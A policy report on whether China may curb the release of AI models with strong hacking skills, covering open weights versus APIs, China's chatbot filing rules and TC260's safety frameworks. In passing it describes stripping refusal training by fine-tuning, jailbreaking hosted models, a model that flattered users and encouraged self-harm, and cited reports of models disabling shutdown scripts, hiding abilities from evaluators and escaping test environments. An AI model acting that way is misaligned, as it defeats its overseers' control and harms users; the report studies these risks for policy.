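# Will China restrict the release of highly capable AI models on cyber-safety grounds, and can the US influence the rules?

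## What would it mean for China to restrict the release of an AI model?

Chinese companies supply practically all of the up-to-date AI language models that anyone can download and run, according to Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford (*Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, Transpacifica, July 2026). The Chinese government has mostly encouraged these models, and *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) traces official support for open AI development back to at least 2017. During 2026, however, the strongest models became good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and in October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed adding advanced AI to its list of controlled exports. China might now hold back its best models because they could help hackers, and it is unclear whether the United States can influence the rules. "Restricting a release"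 could mean several different measures, and to understand them, one first needs to know what a developer releases.

### Weights, downloads and APIs

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers, which then determine the model's output for any given input. Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, has more than 2 trillion of them. Anyone with the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model.

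A developer can keep the model's weights to itself and sell access. Customers then send requests to the developer's servers through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another). Or the developer can post the weights for download, which makes the model "open-weight". People often call such models open source, which usually overstates how open they are. The training data and code for most Chinese models stay private, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

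The choice settles who controls the model afterwards.

| | Access through an API | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who can filter requests and answers? | The developer | Whoever runs the copy, and that person can switch the filter off |
| Who can monitor use? | The developer | Nobody centrally |
| Who can modify the model? | The developer, plus customers where it sells a customisation service | Anyone with a copy |
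| Who can recall it? | The developer, at any time | Nobody |

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can also set rate limits, detect unusual activity and cut off users, but the developer loses all of these controls over any copy that someone downloads.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version. It can't do the same with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, because users have downloaded their own copies. They were downloading it more than 3 million times a month when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cases.

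Modification is the bigger worry. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and the released weights retain that training, but it is easy to remove. The usual method is fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on new examples. A small number of harmful examples can be enough, and an attacker can get the model itself to write them, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Casper and colleagues report that there are already thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

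In practice, hosted and downloadable models differ less sharply than the table suggests. Users get around hosted models' refusals with cleverly worded prompts, and the customisation services that some companies sell can also override safeguards. Not everyone who can download a frontier model, one at or near the world's highest capability, can run it. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. That cost is a bigger barrier to individuals than to governments or well-funded criminals. It also protects less than it seems to, because one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and post the altered copy for everyone else.

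Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. A developer that starts with an API can still publish the weights a year later. If Beijing ordered a company to withdraw an open model, the company might formally comply by taking down its download page, but copies would stay online. A restriction therefore has to come before publication, and it is too late to restrict models already out, such as Kimi K3.

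### Four ways to restrict a release

The bluntest measure would be to bar developers from publishing a model's weights. Customers, including foreign ones, could still use the model through an API, and the developer could still filter and monitor its use or withdraw access. But users could no longer run the model privately, study its internals or adapt it, which are the main reasons people want open weights. Companies sometimes withhold weights by choice. In 2026 Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, offered the most powerful version of its Qwen 3.6 model only through its API, and Webster thinks business reasons are the most likely explanation.

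A regulator could instead let the developer release the weights only after removing dangerous capabilities. The more durable way to do this is to leave hazardous material out of the training data, since nobody can reactivate a skill that the model never learned. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted later tampering far better than models patched after training. One filtering method that Casper and colleagues describe used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Most of the encouraging results concern biology. Hacking is harder because finding a flaw to repair it takes largely the same skill as finding it to break in, and Casper and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Filtering also cannot stop a user from supplying the missing information in a prompt.

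A developer can limit access to approved users, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to organisations it trusted. Z.ai set a Chinese precedent on 14 August. Citing the risk of misuse, it let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API. It published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations, so the limit only delayed their release. A developer could also let only approved users download the weights, but it would then rely on every user to keep the file secure, since a single leak has the same effect as publication.

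The last possibility is to require licences for transfers abroad, without restricting a model's use inside China. China already has an official catalogue that bans the export of some technologies and requires a licence for others, while unlisted technology may leave freely, as the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The October proposal, Announcement 48, would add 23 AI technologies to the catalogue. The Ministry of Commerce's test for an export is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside, and selling API access to foreigners does not meet it, according to the official questions and answers reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Giving a foreign customer the model's weights counts as an export. Because foreigners can download any weights posted publicly, an export rule can also restrict publication, depending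 on how easily officials grant licences for open releases.

### The agencies and the companies

Five Chinese bodies recur in this report. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and runs the registration that a public AI service must complete before launch. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers export controls, and Reuters reported in July that the ministry had led meetings with AI companies about limiting foreign access to their best models. MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology jointly revise the export catalogue. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, led the security review that undid Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, writes the main AI safety standards and recommends that open-source developers warn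 users about risks and spell out prohibited uses.

Three start-ups became known for publishing their models' weights: DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou; Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models; and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, a Tsinghua University spin-off that makes the GLM models. Alibaba's Qwen family became the most downloaded on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in September 2025. Alibaba later kept its top Qwen 3.6 model closed, then resumed publishing the weights of its largest models with Qwen 3.8. Meinhardt and colleagues also count Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, among the large companies that develop open models, although by July 2026 ByteDance was keeping its top products closed.

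These releases also spread through modified versions. In September 2025, 63% of the new modified models on Hugging Face were based on a Chinese model, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Some open releases now come with commercial conditions. Moonshot and Alibaba have sought a share of revenue from outside companies that sell access to their models. Such terms may bind a cloud provider, but they will not stop criminals from using the models.

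### "Cyber-safety grounds" and the word *anquan*

A government restricts a model on cyber-safety grounds when it aims to prevent the model from helping people break into or damage computer systems. MOFCOM's spokesperson gave a reason of this kind in October, warning that AI that generates and mutates malicious code by itself could be used to attack critical infrastructure, the defence industry or core government systems, and that "non-state actors" might get hold of it.

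Officials may also restrict a model for reasons other than cyber safety, such as keeping valuable technology from foreign competitors or stopping models trained on sensitive national data from leaving the country. ChinaTalk sorts the October proposals into controls that protect intellectual property and controls that protect state security, and quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping treats protecting intellectual property as part of protecting state security. So if Beijing holds back a powerful model, that alone would not prove that concern about hacking was the reason.

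Official language adds to the difficulty because Mandarin generally has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". In English-language AI debates, "safety" usually means preventing an AI system from doing harm, while "security" means protecting computers, or a state, against enemies. Chinese officials can use *anquan* without specifying which they mean. The word is translated as "security" in TC260's full name and as "safety" in the title of its main guidance on AI, the AI Safety Governance Framework.

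Translators render *anquan* as either "safety" or "security". MOFCOM's first stated aim in October was to keep AI *anquan kekong*. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) translates this as "the safety and controllability" of the technology, and *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, in the state-run Global Times, has "safe and controllable". MOFCOM's statement later mentions an *anquan* bottom line, which the Associated Press report in Boston 25 News, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, translates as "the security bottom line". Webster's translation of a speech Xi gave in July has "ensure security and controllability".

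A promise of *anquan* can correctly be read as a promise of models that criminals cannot misuse, networks that keep out foreign spies, or political stability at home. "Control" is also ambiguous. Webster cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment as saying that in Xi's speech the word covers more than an AI system going rogue. The examples given with a word are a better guide to its meaning than the word itself, and a speech that promises *anquan* without examples could mean almost any of these things. MOFCOM named malicious code and the systems it might hit, so the cyber reading is well supported for that part of the proposal.

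### Timeline, April to December 2026

- April: Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to organisations it trusts. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its V4 model.
- June: The US Commerce Department asks Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restrictions later end.
- July: Reuters reports MOFCOM's meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. On 17 July Xi speaks at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.
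- September: TC260 publishes version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September. The US and China launch a consultation framework and a crisis line for advanced AI, according to The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry*.
- 16 October: MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology issue Announcement 48, with comments due by 15 November. Exporters of the listed technologies must register from the same day, notes Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).
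- 19 November to 3 December: A US rule on overseas data centres that supply computing power to Chinese companies takes effect on 19 November. On 3 December, VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, due in November, is behind schedule.

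## What do China's existing AI rules control?

China's binding AI rules apply to services that people in mainland China can use, and they deal mainly with the content those services produce. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and other agencies issued them between 2022 and 2025, starting with rules for the algorithms behind news feeds. None of them requires developers to test whether a model can break into computers, and the most important one, from 2023, does not mention publishing a model's weights. Regulators can therefore supervise a Chinese company's chatbot closely but have very little oversight of the downloadable model behind it.

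### From news feeds to chatbots

The oldest of the four sets of rules, the 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms, binds companies that use these algorithms to serve internet users in China, for example to choose the next video in an app. According to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a later CAC campaign targeted rigged lists of trending topics, feeds that trap people in "information cocoons", higher prices for loyal customers and algorithms that harm gig workers.

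These companies must also file their algorithms with the CAC if their services have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which roughly means that the services can sway or organise large numbers of people. According to the Guangzhou city government's filing guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, Article 24 gives them ten working days after launch to submit details of the service, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. Filing therefore began as a way to notify the regulator, not to request permission.

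The rules for chatbots keep the same trigger, which depends on a service's audience, not the model's abilities. A weak chatbot with a million users would trigger them, but a model that can hack into banks probably would not if it were sold privately to ten companies.

The deep-synthesis rules followed in January 2023. They apply to services that generate or alter text, images, sound or video, such as face-swapping and voice-cloning apps, and require providers to label synthetic material that could mislead people. They soon affected chatbots too. On 31 July 2023 a leading app store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services. It told the developers that they lacked the licences to operate in China and referred them to the deep-synthesis rules, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (Xie and Zhao, 2023), an analysis from the law firm Han Kun.

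The Chinese central government's main rules for chatbots, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect two weeks later. They apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, whether through an app or an API. Article 4 requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism, obscenity or false information. Providers must also respect copyright and privacy and prevent discrimination. Article 14 is the most relevant to hacking. It requires a provider that finds a user doing something illegal to warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report the matter. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services that meet the audience trigger.

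The final text has milder penalties than the CAC first proposed, with no fines and no power to end a service permanently (PwC China, 2023, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地*). Officials can still punish violations under other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those statutes don't cover a violation, officials can issue warnings and order corrections, and can suspend the service if the company refuses to make them or the case is serious.

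Since 1 September 2025, China's labelling rules have required AI-generated text, images, audio and video to carry a visible notice, such as a watermark, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The synthetic content itself triggers the rules. In February 2026 the CAC concluded investigations into several platforms that had carried unlabelled material, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China: Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases* (2026).

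China's existing AI rules are mainly about information control. The scholars Mimi Zou and Lu Zhang, who analysed the Interim Measures, also find that the measures aim particularly at the safety of information content. But the rules also protect consumers, authors and people whose faces are pasted into videos, and many democracies have laws for the same purposes. The political controls are more distinctive and come with the most detailed tests.

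### Taking a chatbot through filing

Since November 2025, the national standard GB/T 45654 has set the criteria for assessing the safety of new chatbots offered to the Chinese public. TC260 drew up the standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), with help from organisations including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek. It is formally only a recommendation, but its introduction lists filing as one of its uses, and a company that ignored it would have little evidence of safety to show the regulator.

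The checks begin before training. The start-up samples each potential data source, such as a website or a purchased dataset, and rejects any with too much "illegal and unhealthy" material. After collecting the data, it samples every source again. It then filters the remaining data using keywords, human spot checks and classifiers (models that sort text or images into categories). The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries and be updated weekly.

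Next the start-up writes at least 2,000 questions to test whether the model gives forbidden answers, covering every risk on an official list, and renews them monthly. People grade the answers to one random sample of questions and software grades another. Both grade the model's raw output, before the finished service filters it. The start-up therefore has to train the right behaviour into the weights, and if it later publishes them, they keep that training until somebody removes it.

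The refusal tests use two banks of questions, one that the chatbot should decline and one that it should answer. The second bank covers subjects that include China's political system, its history, its ethnic groups and its "heroic martyrs". A developer therefore can't pass by making the chatbot refuse every question about China, because the chatbot also has to produce acceptable answers.

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
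|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Not fixed | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data | 96% clean |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all data | 98% clean |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions for people, 1,000 for software | 90% clean in each check |
| Questions it should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
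| Questions it should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The company can run these tests itself. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which preceded the standard, required an in-house report to be signed by the company's legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment and the person in charge of its legal side. The company applies to the provincial office of the CAC, which forwards the application to the national office. If the service passes, the CAC publishes its filing number. A company that builds a public service on a model already filed, for example through an API, goes through a separate procedure called registration instead.

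After launch, the start-up must monitor what users type, suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden material, and run a new in-house assessment after each important update. Article 19 of the Interim Measures also requires it to explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors if they ask.

### Thirty-one risks and no test for hacking

The pass marks count an answer as clean if it contains none of 31 risks, which the 2025 standard sorts into five groups.

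| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, spreading obscenity or false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets, unfair competition |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to physical or mental health |
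| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or critical infrastructure |

All 31 risks listed in the standard are faults in the training data or in the model's output. The first two groups, 17 risks in total, concern content in the sense of speech that the state finds politically or morally unacceptable. These are also the risks for which the standard requires keyword lists. Another 12 concern violations of commercial and personal rights, and two concern accuracy. None concerns a dangerous capability, such as skill at finding software flaws or designing weapons.

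A regulator could interpret the list broadly, since its first group ends with "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", which might include working malware. A careful company could then add questions about malware to its question bank. But such a test would measure only how often the model produces malicious code when asked, not how good it is at hacking. The 90% pass mark would also be poorly suited to malware, because officials can delete an offensive answer or make the company correct it, whereas an attacker may need only one answer that works.

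The standard does contain some security measures in the technical sense. Developers must look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), fix vulnerabilities in the software they use, and monitor inputs for attacks. These measures protect the AI service from hackers but would do little to stop hackers from using it.

TC260's 2024 document told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to pay attention to its use for writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. It included no test for these risks, and the 2025 standard omits the passage. TC260 has instead addressed such risks in its non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework.

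Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, agree that the current rules mainly target harmful content and security problems and do little to prevent catastrophes. They are more hopeful about the numerical thresholds, which they take as a sign that regulators are willing to impose capability-based standards. This reads too much into the thresholds, which measure how much bad material a sample contains and how often the model refuses a question, not what the model can do. The standard does show that Chinese regulators can turn a vague political demand into a detailed test and get companies to run it. They could presumably do the same for hacking once they agreed on what to measure.

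### What officials enforce

The filing system is large and growing quickly. In April 2025, 346 generative AI services had completed filing. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 had done so and another 955 applications or functions had registered, according to CAC figures in Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms* (2026).

The CAC also runs yearly clean-up campaigns. In 2025 it dealt with more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products between April and June, according to The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025). The 2026 campaign was much bigger. In the first phase, authorities suspended over 26,000 accounts and removed more than 6 million pieces of content and over 14,000 products, including websites, apps and AI agents, according to Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification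 campaign* (2026). In the second phase, they removed another 5.61 million pieces of content, acted against more than 49,000 accounts and dealt with over 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

These totals are better evidence of effort than of success, because nobody knows how much forbidden material remained online. The list of targets is more informative. The first phase covered unfiled models, weak filters, unsafe or poisoned training data, missing labels and illegal uses of AI. The second covered false information, impersonation, vulgarity, harm to minors, fake crowds of commenters and "digital swill", the CAC's term for muddled machine-made content. *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information* (Jiang, 2026) reports that in June the CAC announced penalties for accounts that had used AI to invent military news, which the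 CAC said had damaged the army's image.

The last of the seven problems targeted in the campaign's first phase is "inadequate safety management of open-source models", according to HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息*. The published results include the removal of nine illegal open-source datasets but no action against any model's weights. Hacking hardly appears in the results. The only example related to it in etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品* (2026), the fuller account of the first phase, is the developer MiniMax, which the CAC credited with blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software.

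Chinese police have criticised this emphasis. On 6 December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security published the results of its year-long inspection of filed and registered AI services. More than 60% of the companies had problems with how they sourced, labelled or used training data, and over 200 services had not carried out the cybersecurity grading that Chinese law requires of computer networks. The bureau complained that most operators still focus their protections on making models "say fewer wrong things" and cannot verifiably control outputs or flows of data, according to ITHome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026). Some APIs lacked proper identity checks or limits on use, which could help criminals. The bureau added that filing is an entry procedure and does not prove that a service is safe.

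The training-data findings also cast doubt on the filing tests. On paper, these companies had already met detailed data requirements. At one leading developer, outside suppliers handled data labelers' qualifications and training without the developer's knowledge or oversight. Editors at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who worked on the English translation of the 2025 standard, had already questioned how far officials could enforce its stricter parts in such a fast-moving and competitive industry.

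### Where the rules leave downloadable weights

The Interim Measures do not mention open weights, so whether they cover the release of open weights depends on how they define a service. Article 2 applies them to anyone using generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China, which excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. It exempts companies, universities and other organisations that research, develop or use the technology without offering it as a service to that public.

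The drafters deliberately narrowed the scope of the Measures. The draft that the CAC published for comment in April 2023 covered people who "research, develop or use" generative AI products to serve the public. Han Kun's comparison of the two texts, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), shows that the final version removed the words for research and development. Three of the firm's lawyers, Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), credited public feedback for the change and wrote in *平衡与发展* that it greatly reduced the burden on companies still developing a model. A laboratory can therefore train a model with exceptional hacking skills and use it internally without triggering any duty under the Measures.

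Article 22 defines generative AI technology as models and related techniques, and a provider as someone who uses that technology to provide a service, "through programmable interfaces and other means". On this wording, a company that posts model weights is distributing technology rather than providing a service. Someone who downloads the weights and builds a chatbot for the mainland public becomes a provider and has to file. A company that downloads them for internal work does not have to file, and neither does a developer whose API serves only customers abroad.

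Publishing a model's weights on a foreign website such as Hugging Face most clearly falls outside the rules, because the developer runs no service there for the mainland public. A Chinese download site is harder to classify because its main audience is the mainland public. The CAC could argue that a download is one of the "other means" of providing a service. That argument looks weak, since weights generate nothing until somebody runs them, but Chinese regulators interpret their own rules and courts seldom stop them.

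So far, practice has followed the narrow reading. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), from the Bulgarian outlet Actualno, reports that Chinese regulation has mostly affected public online services inside the country, and that developers have treated the weights they post on international platforms as research tools. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) states that the Interim Measures apply to both open and closed models. That is correct for a public chatbot that runs on an open model, but readers could wrongly take it to mean that the CAC must clear the model for download.

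The gap is a little smaller in practice, because the leading developers of open models also run chatbots in China and have to file those, so some version of their models goes through the content tests. But the Measures don't require a developer to wait for the result before posting the weights. TC260's 2024 document told companies that built services on another firm's foundation model to choose one that had been through filing, which gave developers a reason to file open models they wanted Chinese businesses to adopt. The 2025 standard has no such clause.

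The newer standard covers models that run on a user's own device, but it assumes the provider stays in contact with the device. The provider must activate the service through official channels, update its keyword filters and send out security fixes whenever the device goes online. A person who downloads only the model's weights can run the model without any of these measures.

### Does China already have a release gate?

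Analysts disagree about whether Beijing could use its existing rules to stop a dangerous model. The consultancy Trivium China wrote in July 2026 that regulators currently have no standard way to block a model before release or decide who may have access to it (*Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026)). Hogue-Spears (2026), in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, argues that the filing system China published in 2023 is already a release gate and would only need to be extended. Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what is being released and whether "can block" means a legal power, a working procedure or a phone call from an official.

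| What the developer releases | Formal power under the AI rules | Established procedure | Informal pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public chatbot or API in mainland China | Assessment, filing, inspection and suspension | Filing, with tests of content but not of hacking ability | Strong |
| A service only for customers abroad | None | None | Strong, as MOFCOM's meetings with companies suggest |
| Downloadable weights | None that is clear | None | Probably strong |

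Chinese officials treat filing as a condition of putting a public AI service online, which is stricter than the written rules. Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires an assessment and a filing, but it does not say that a service must wait for approval, and it uses the procedure in the 2022 rules, which allows ten days after launch to file. Article 23 deals separately with services that need a permit under other laws. In practice, however, the police bureau calls filing an "entry procedure", and Huawei's app store now checks whether an AI app has filed. A company that launches without filing risks an order to suspend the service, and app stores may refuse to carry it.

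But the filing process was not designed to decide who may use a model with strong hacking skills. Although the CAC can keep an unfiled chatbot from the public, the filing rules give it no standard way to approve a model only for vetted security companies. It also has no cyber test to base that decision on. Trivium is therefore right about access. It is also right about blocking if "a model" means the weights or a version for foreign customers.

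Hogue-Spears is more convincing on how easily Beijing could adapt the system. He suggests that regulators could add a report on cyber capabilities to the filing, attach conditions on access, and tighten the rules for retrained models, which he thinks would require new standards but no new legal theory. He is probably right about hosted services, because Article 16 already tells agencies to write rules suited to different types and grades of AI, and Article 19 entitles inspectors to technical information. But a new TC260 standard could not extend Article 2 to people who only publish a model's weights. To require clearance for open weights, Beijing would have to amend the Measures or rely on another law, such as the one behind its export catalogue. Hogue-Spears expects open-weight release to be the hardest decision, partly because open models have been China's most successful way of spreading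 its AI abroad.

Informal pressure can reach further than any of these rules. Last summer MOFCOM held meetings with companies about foreign access to their models, including unreleased ones, without needing a new regulation. Local CAC offices also summon companies. In June 2025 the Shanghai office summoned the makers of Zhumengdao, an app whose virtual characters had produced vulgar content, according to Mondaq. A developer that will need the CAC's cooperation for its next filing would find it hard to refuse a request to withhold a model's weights.

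A request from officials could stop a particular release within days, which the filing rules cannot do for open weights. But it is a poor substitute for a procedure, because the developer has no published threshold to test against before it spends money on training, and a rival that officials have not contacted may publish an equally dangerous model the same week.

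## How did cyberattacks and other severe risks enter Chinese AI policy?

Chinese regulators began writing about AI-assisted hacking in 2024. By the autumn of 2026, the government's main guidance on AI risk had a separate section on it, and the minister of state security had ranked it second among AI's dangers, after threats to political stability. But almost everything regulators have written is advice, so it is mostly useful as a clue to what a binding rule on hacking ability might contain.

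### Three versions of TC260's framework

The clearest record of the change is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. It lists risks and suggests countermeasures, but companies have no legal duty to follow it. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster CCTV in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can still measure companies against it.

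The framework is fairly good evidence of what Chinese officials and their advisers worry about, although TC260 also publishes it in English and may intend it partly as diplomacy. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) concludes that its main audience is Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations meetings a week later, and version 1.0 had already led to Chinese standards.

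| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | AI can "lower the threshold for cyberattacks" | Still on the list, but not a main change | Has its own section, which begins with the "spread of cyberattack capabilities" |
| Open-source models | Something to encourage, to secure the supply chain | Make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'" | Users may remove the safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy |
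| Loss of control | AI might one day try to "seize control from humans" | "Prevent loss of control" becomes a governing principle | Reports of models that resisted shutdown or broke out of tests |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) has two entries on hacking. The first covers everyday attacks, such as cracking passwords and sending phishing emails. The second lists cyber weapons alongside nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and describes attacks on many targets through "automatic vulnerability discovering and exploiting". TC260 wrote this 19 months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so Chinese experts had thought of the danger before an American model demonstrated it.

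TC260 proposed few measures against cyberattacks, though. For everyday attacks, the countermeasure in version 1.0 is a mechanism to stop people from tampering with the model, which does not stop hackers from using the model. For cyber weapons, TC260 suggested removing features open to abuse and tracing how AI systems are used, but its examples of what to trace were nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It gave the same examples when it told developers to keep dangerous material out of training data.

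The 2025 changes to the framework that Sheehan and Singer single out concern open models, jobs, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, not hacking. Zhang and colleagues still count cyber weapons among the risks in the framework.

Hacking became prominent with TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), five months after Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview. A new section warns that attackers can now carry out complex attacks by giving AI instructions in ordinary language, and can build and spread weapons that attack by themselves. It says defences relying on fixed rules and known malware samples may fail. TC260 adds that AI's uneven development is upsetting the balance of security capabilities in cyberspace, presumably a reference to the American lead. It also warns that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) might attack a computer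 system, without being told to, to finish a legitimate job.

TC260's view of open models changed more. In 2024 it wanted developers to share AI "under open-source terms" to help secure the supply chain, which it said was threatened by foreign export restrictions, among other things. People's Daily's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* reports that the preface to version 2.0 noted that capable, lightweight open models had made AI much easier to deploy. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, but they find its remedy unsatisfying. TC260 asked for better assessment of flaws that spread from a base model to models built on it, which would not stop a criminal from retraining a model that has no such flaws.

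In version 3.0, TC260 names the two problems that make open weights hard to regulate: users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can update every copy. It also lists faults of closed models, including opaque rules that outsiders struggle to audit, and doesn't say whether open or closed models are more dangerous. It still lists foreign export controls as a risk.

Loss of control first appeared at the end of the list of "ethical risks", next to the idea that AI might become self-aware. A year later TC260 warned of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence and, according to Sheehan and Singer, recommended "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Version 3.0 cites industry reports of models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. Breaking into real systems is also a cyberattack, so a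 test for loss of control might have to measure hacking skill too, even if it was not designed with criminals in mind.

In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system for checking compliance in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, says in the same report that China still lacks routine professional testing of models' safeguards. Both institutions helped write version 3.0, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), so his remark is an unusually direct admission that China still lacks some of the means to apply the guidance.

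### The law and the leadership

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, is the most important binding text to address AI risk in this period. According to Zhang and colleagues, the amendments add language on monitoring and assessing AI risks and overseeing AI security, and they endorse using AI for cyber defence. These are tasks for the state, so a developer would not break the provisions by publishing a dangerous model, but a ministry could cite them when writing rules that bind developers.

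Chinese authorities have also been adding AI to their emergency plans. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, TC260 finished a guide to emergencies at generative AI services, which includes AI-generated cyberattacks among the incidents companies should prepare for. The guide is advisory and applies to companies that run a service, not to developers that only publish model weights.

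Experts have been more specific about hacking. According to Zhang and colleagues, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, reported in November 2025 on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two as high-risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code. This is close to the test that the filing standard lacks, and it shows that at least one official institute had begun to measure this kind of risk.

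In March 2026 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a collection of essays on the misuse of AI by terrorists, criminal gangs and other non-state actors. A month later, Chinese and foreign scientists including Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Yoshua Bengio signed a statement in London. They warned that non-state actors with limited skills could acquire some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). Neither document is binding, but MOFCOM's spokesperson named "non-state actors" as a reason for the export proposal in October, so officials had at least come to share the experts' concern.

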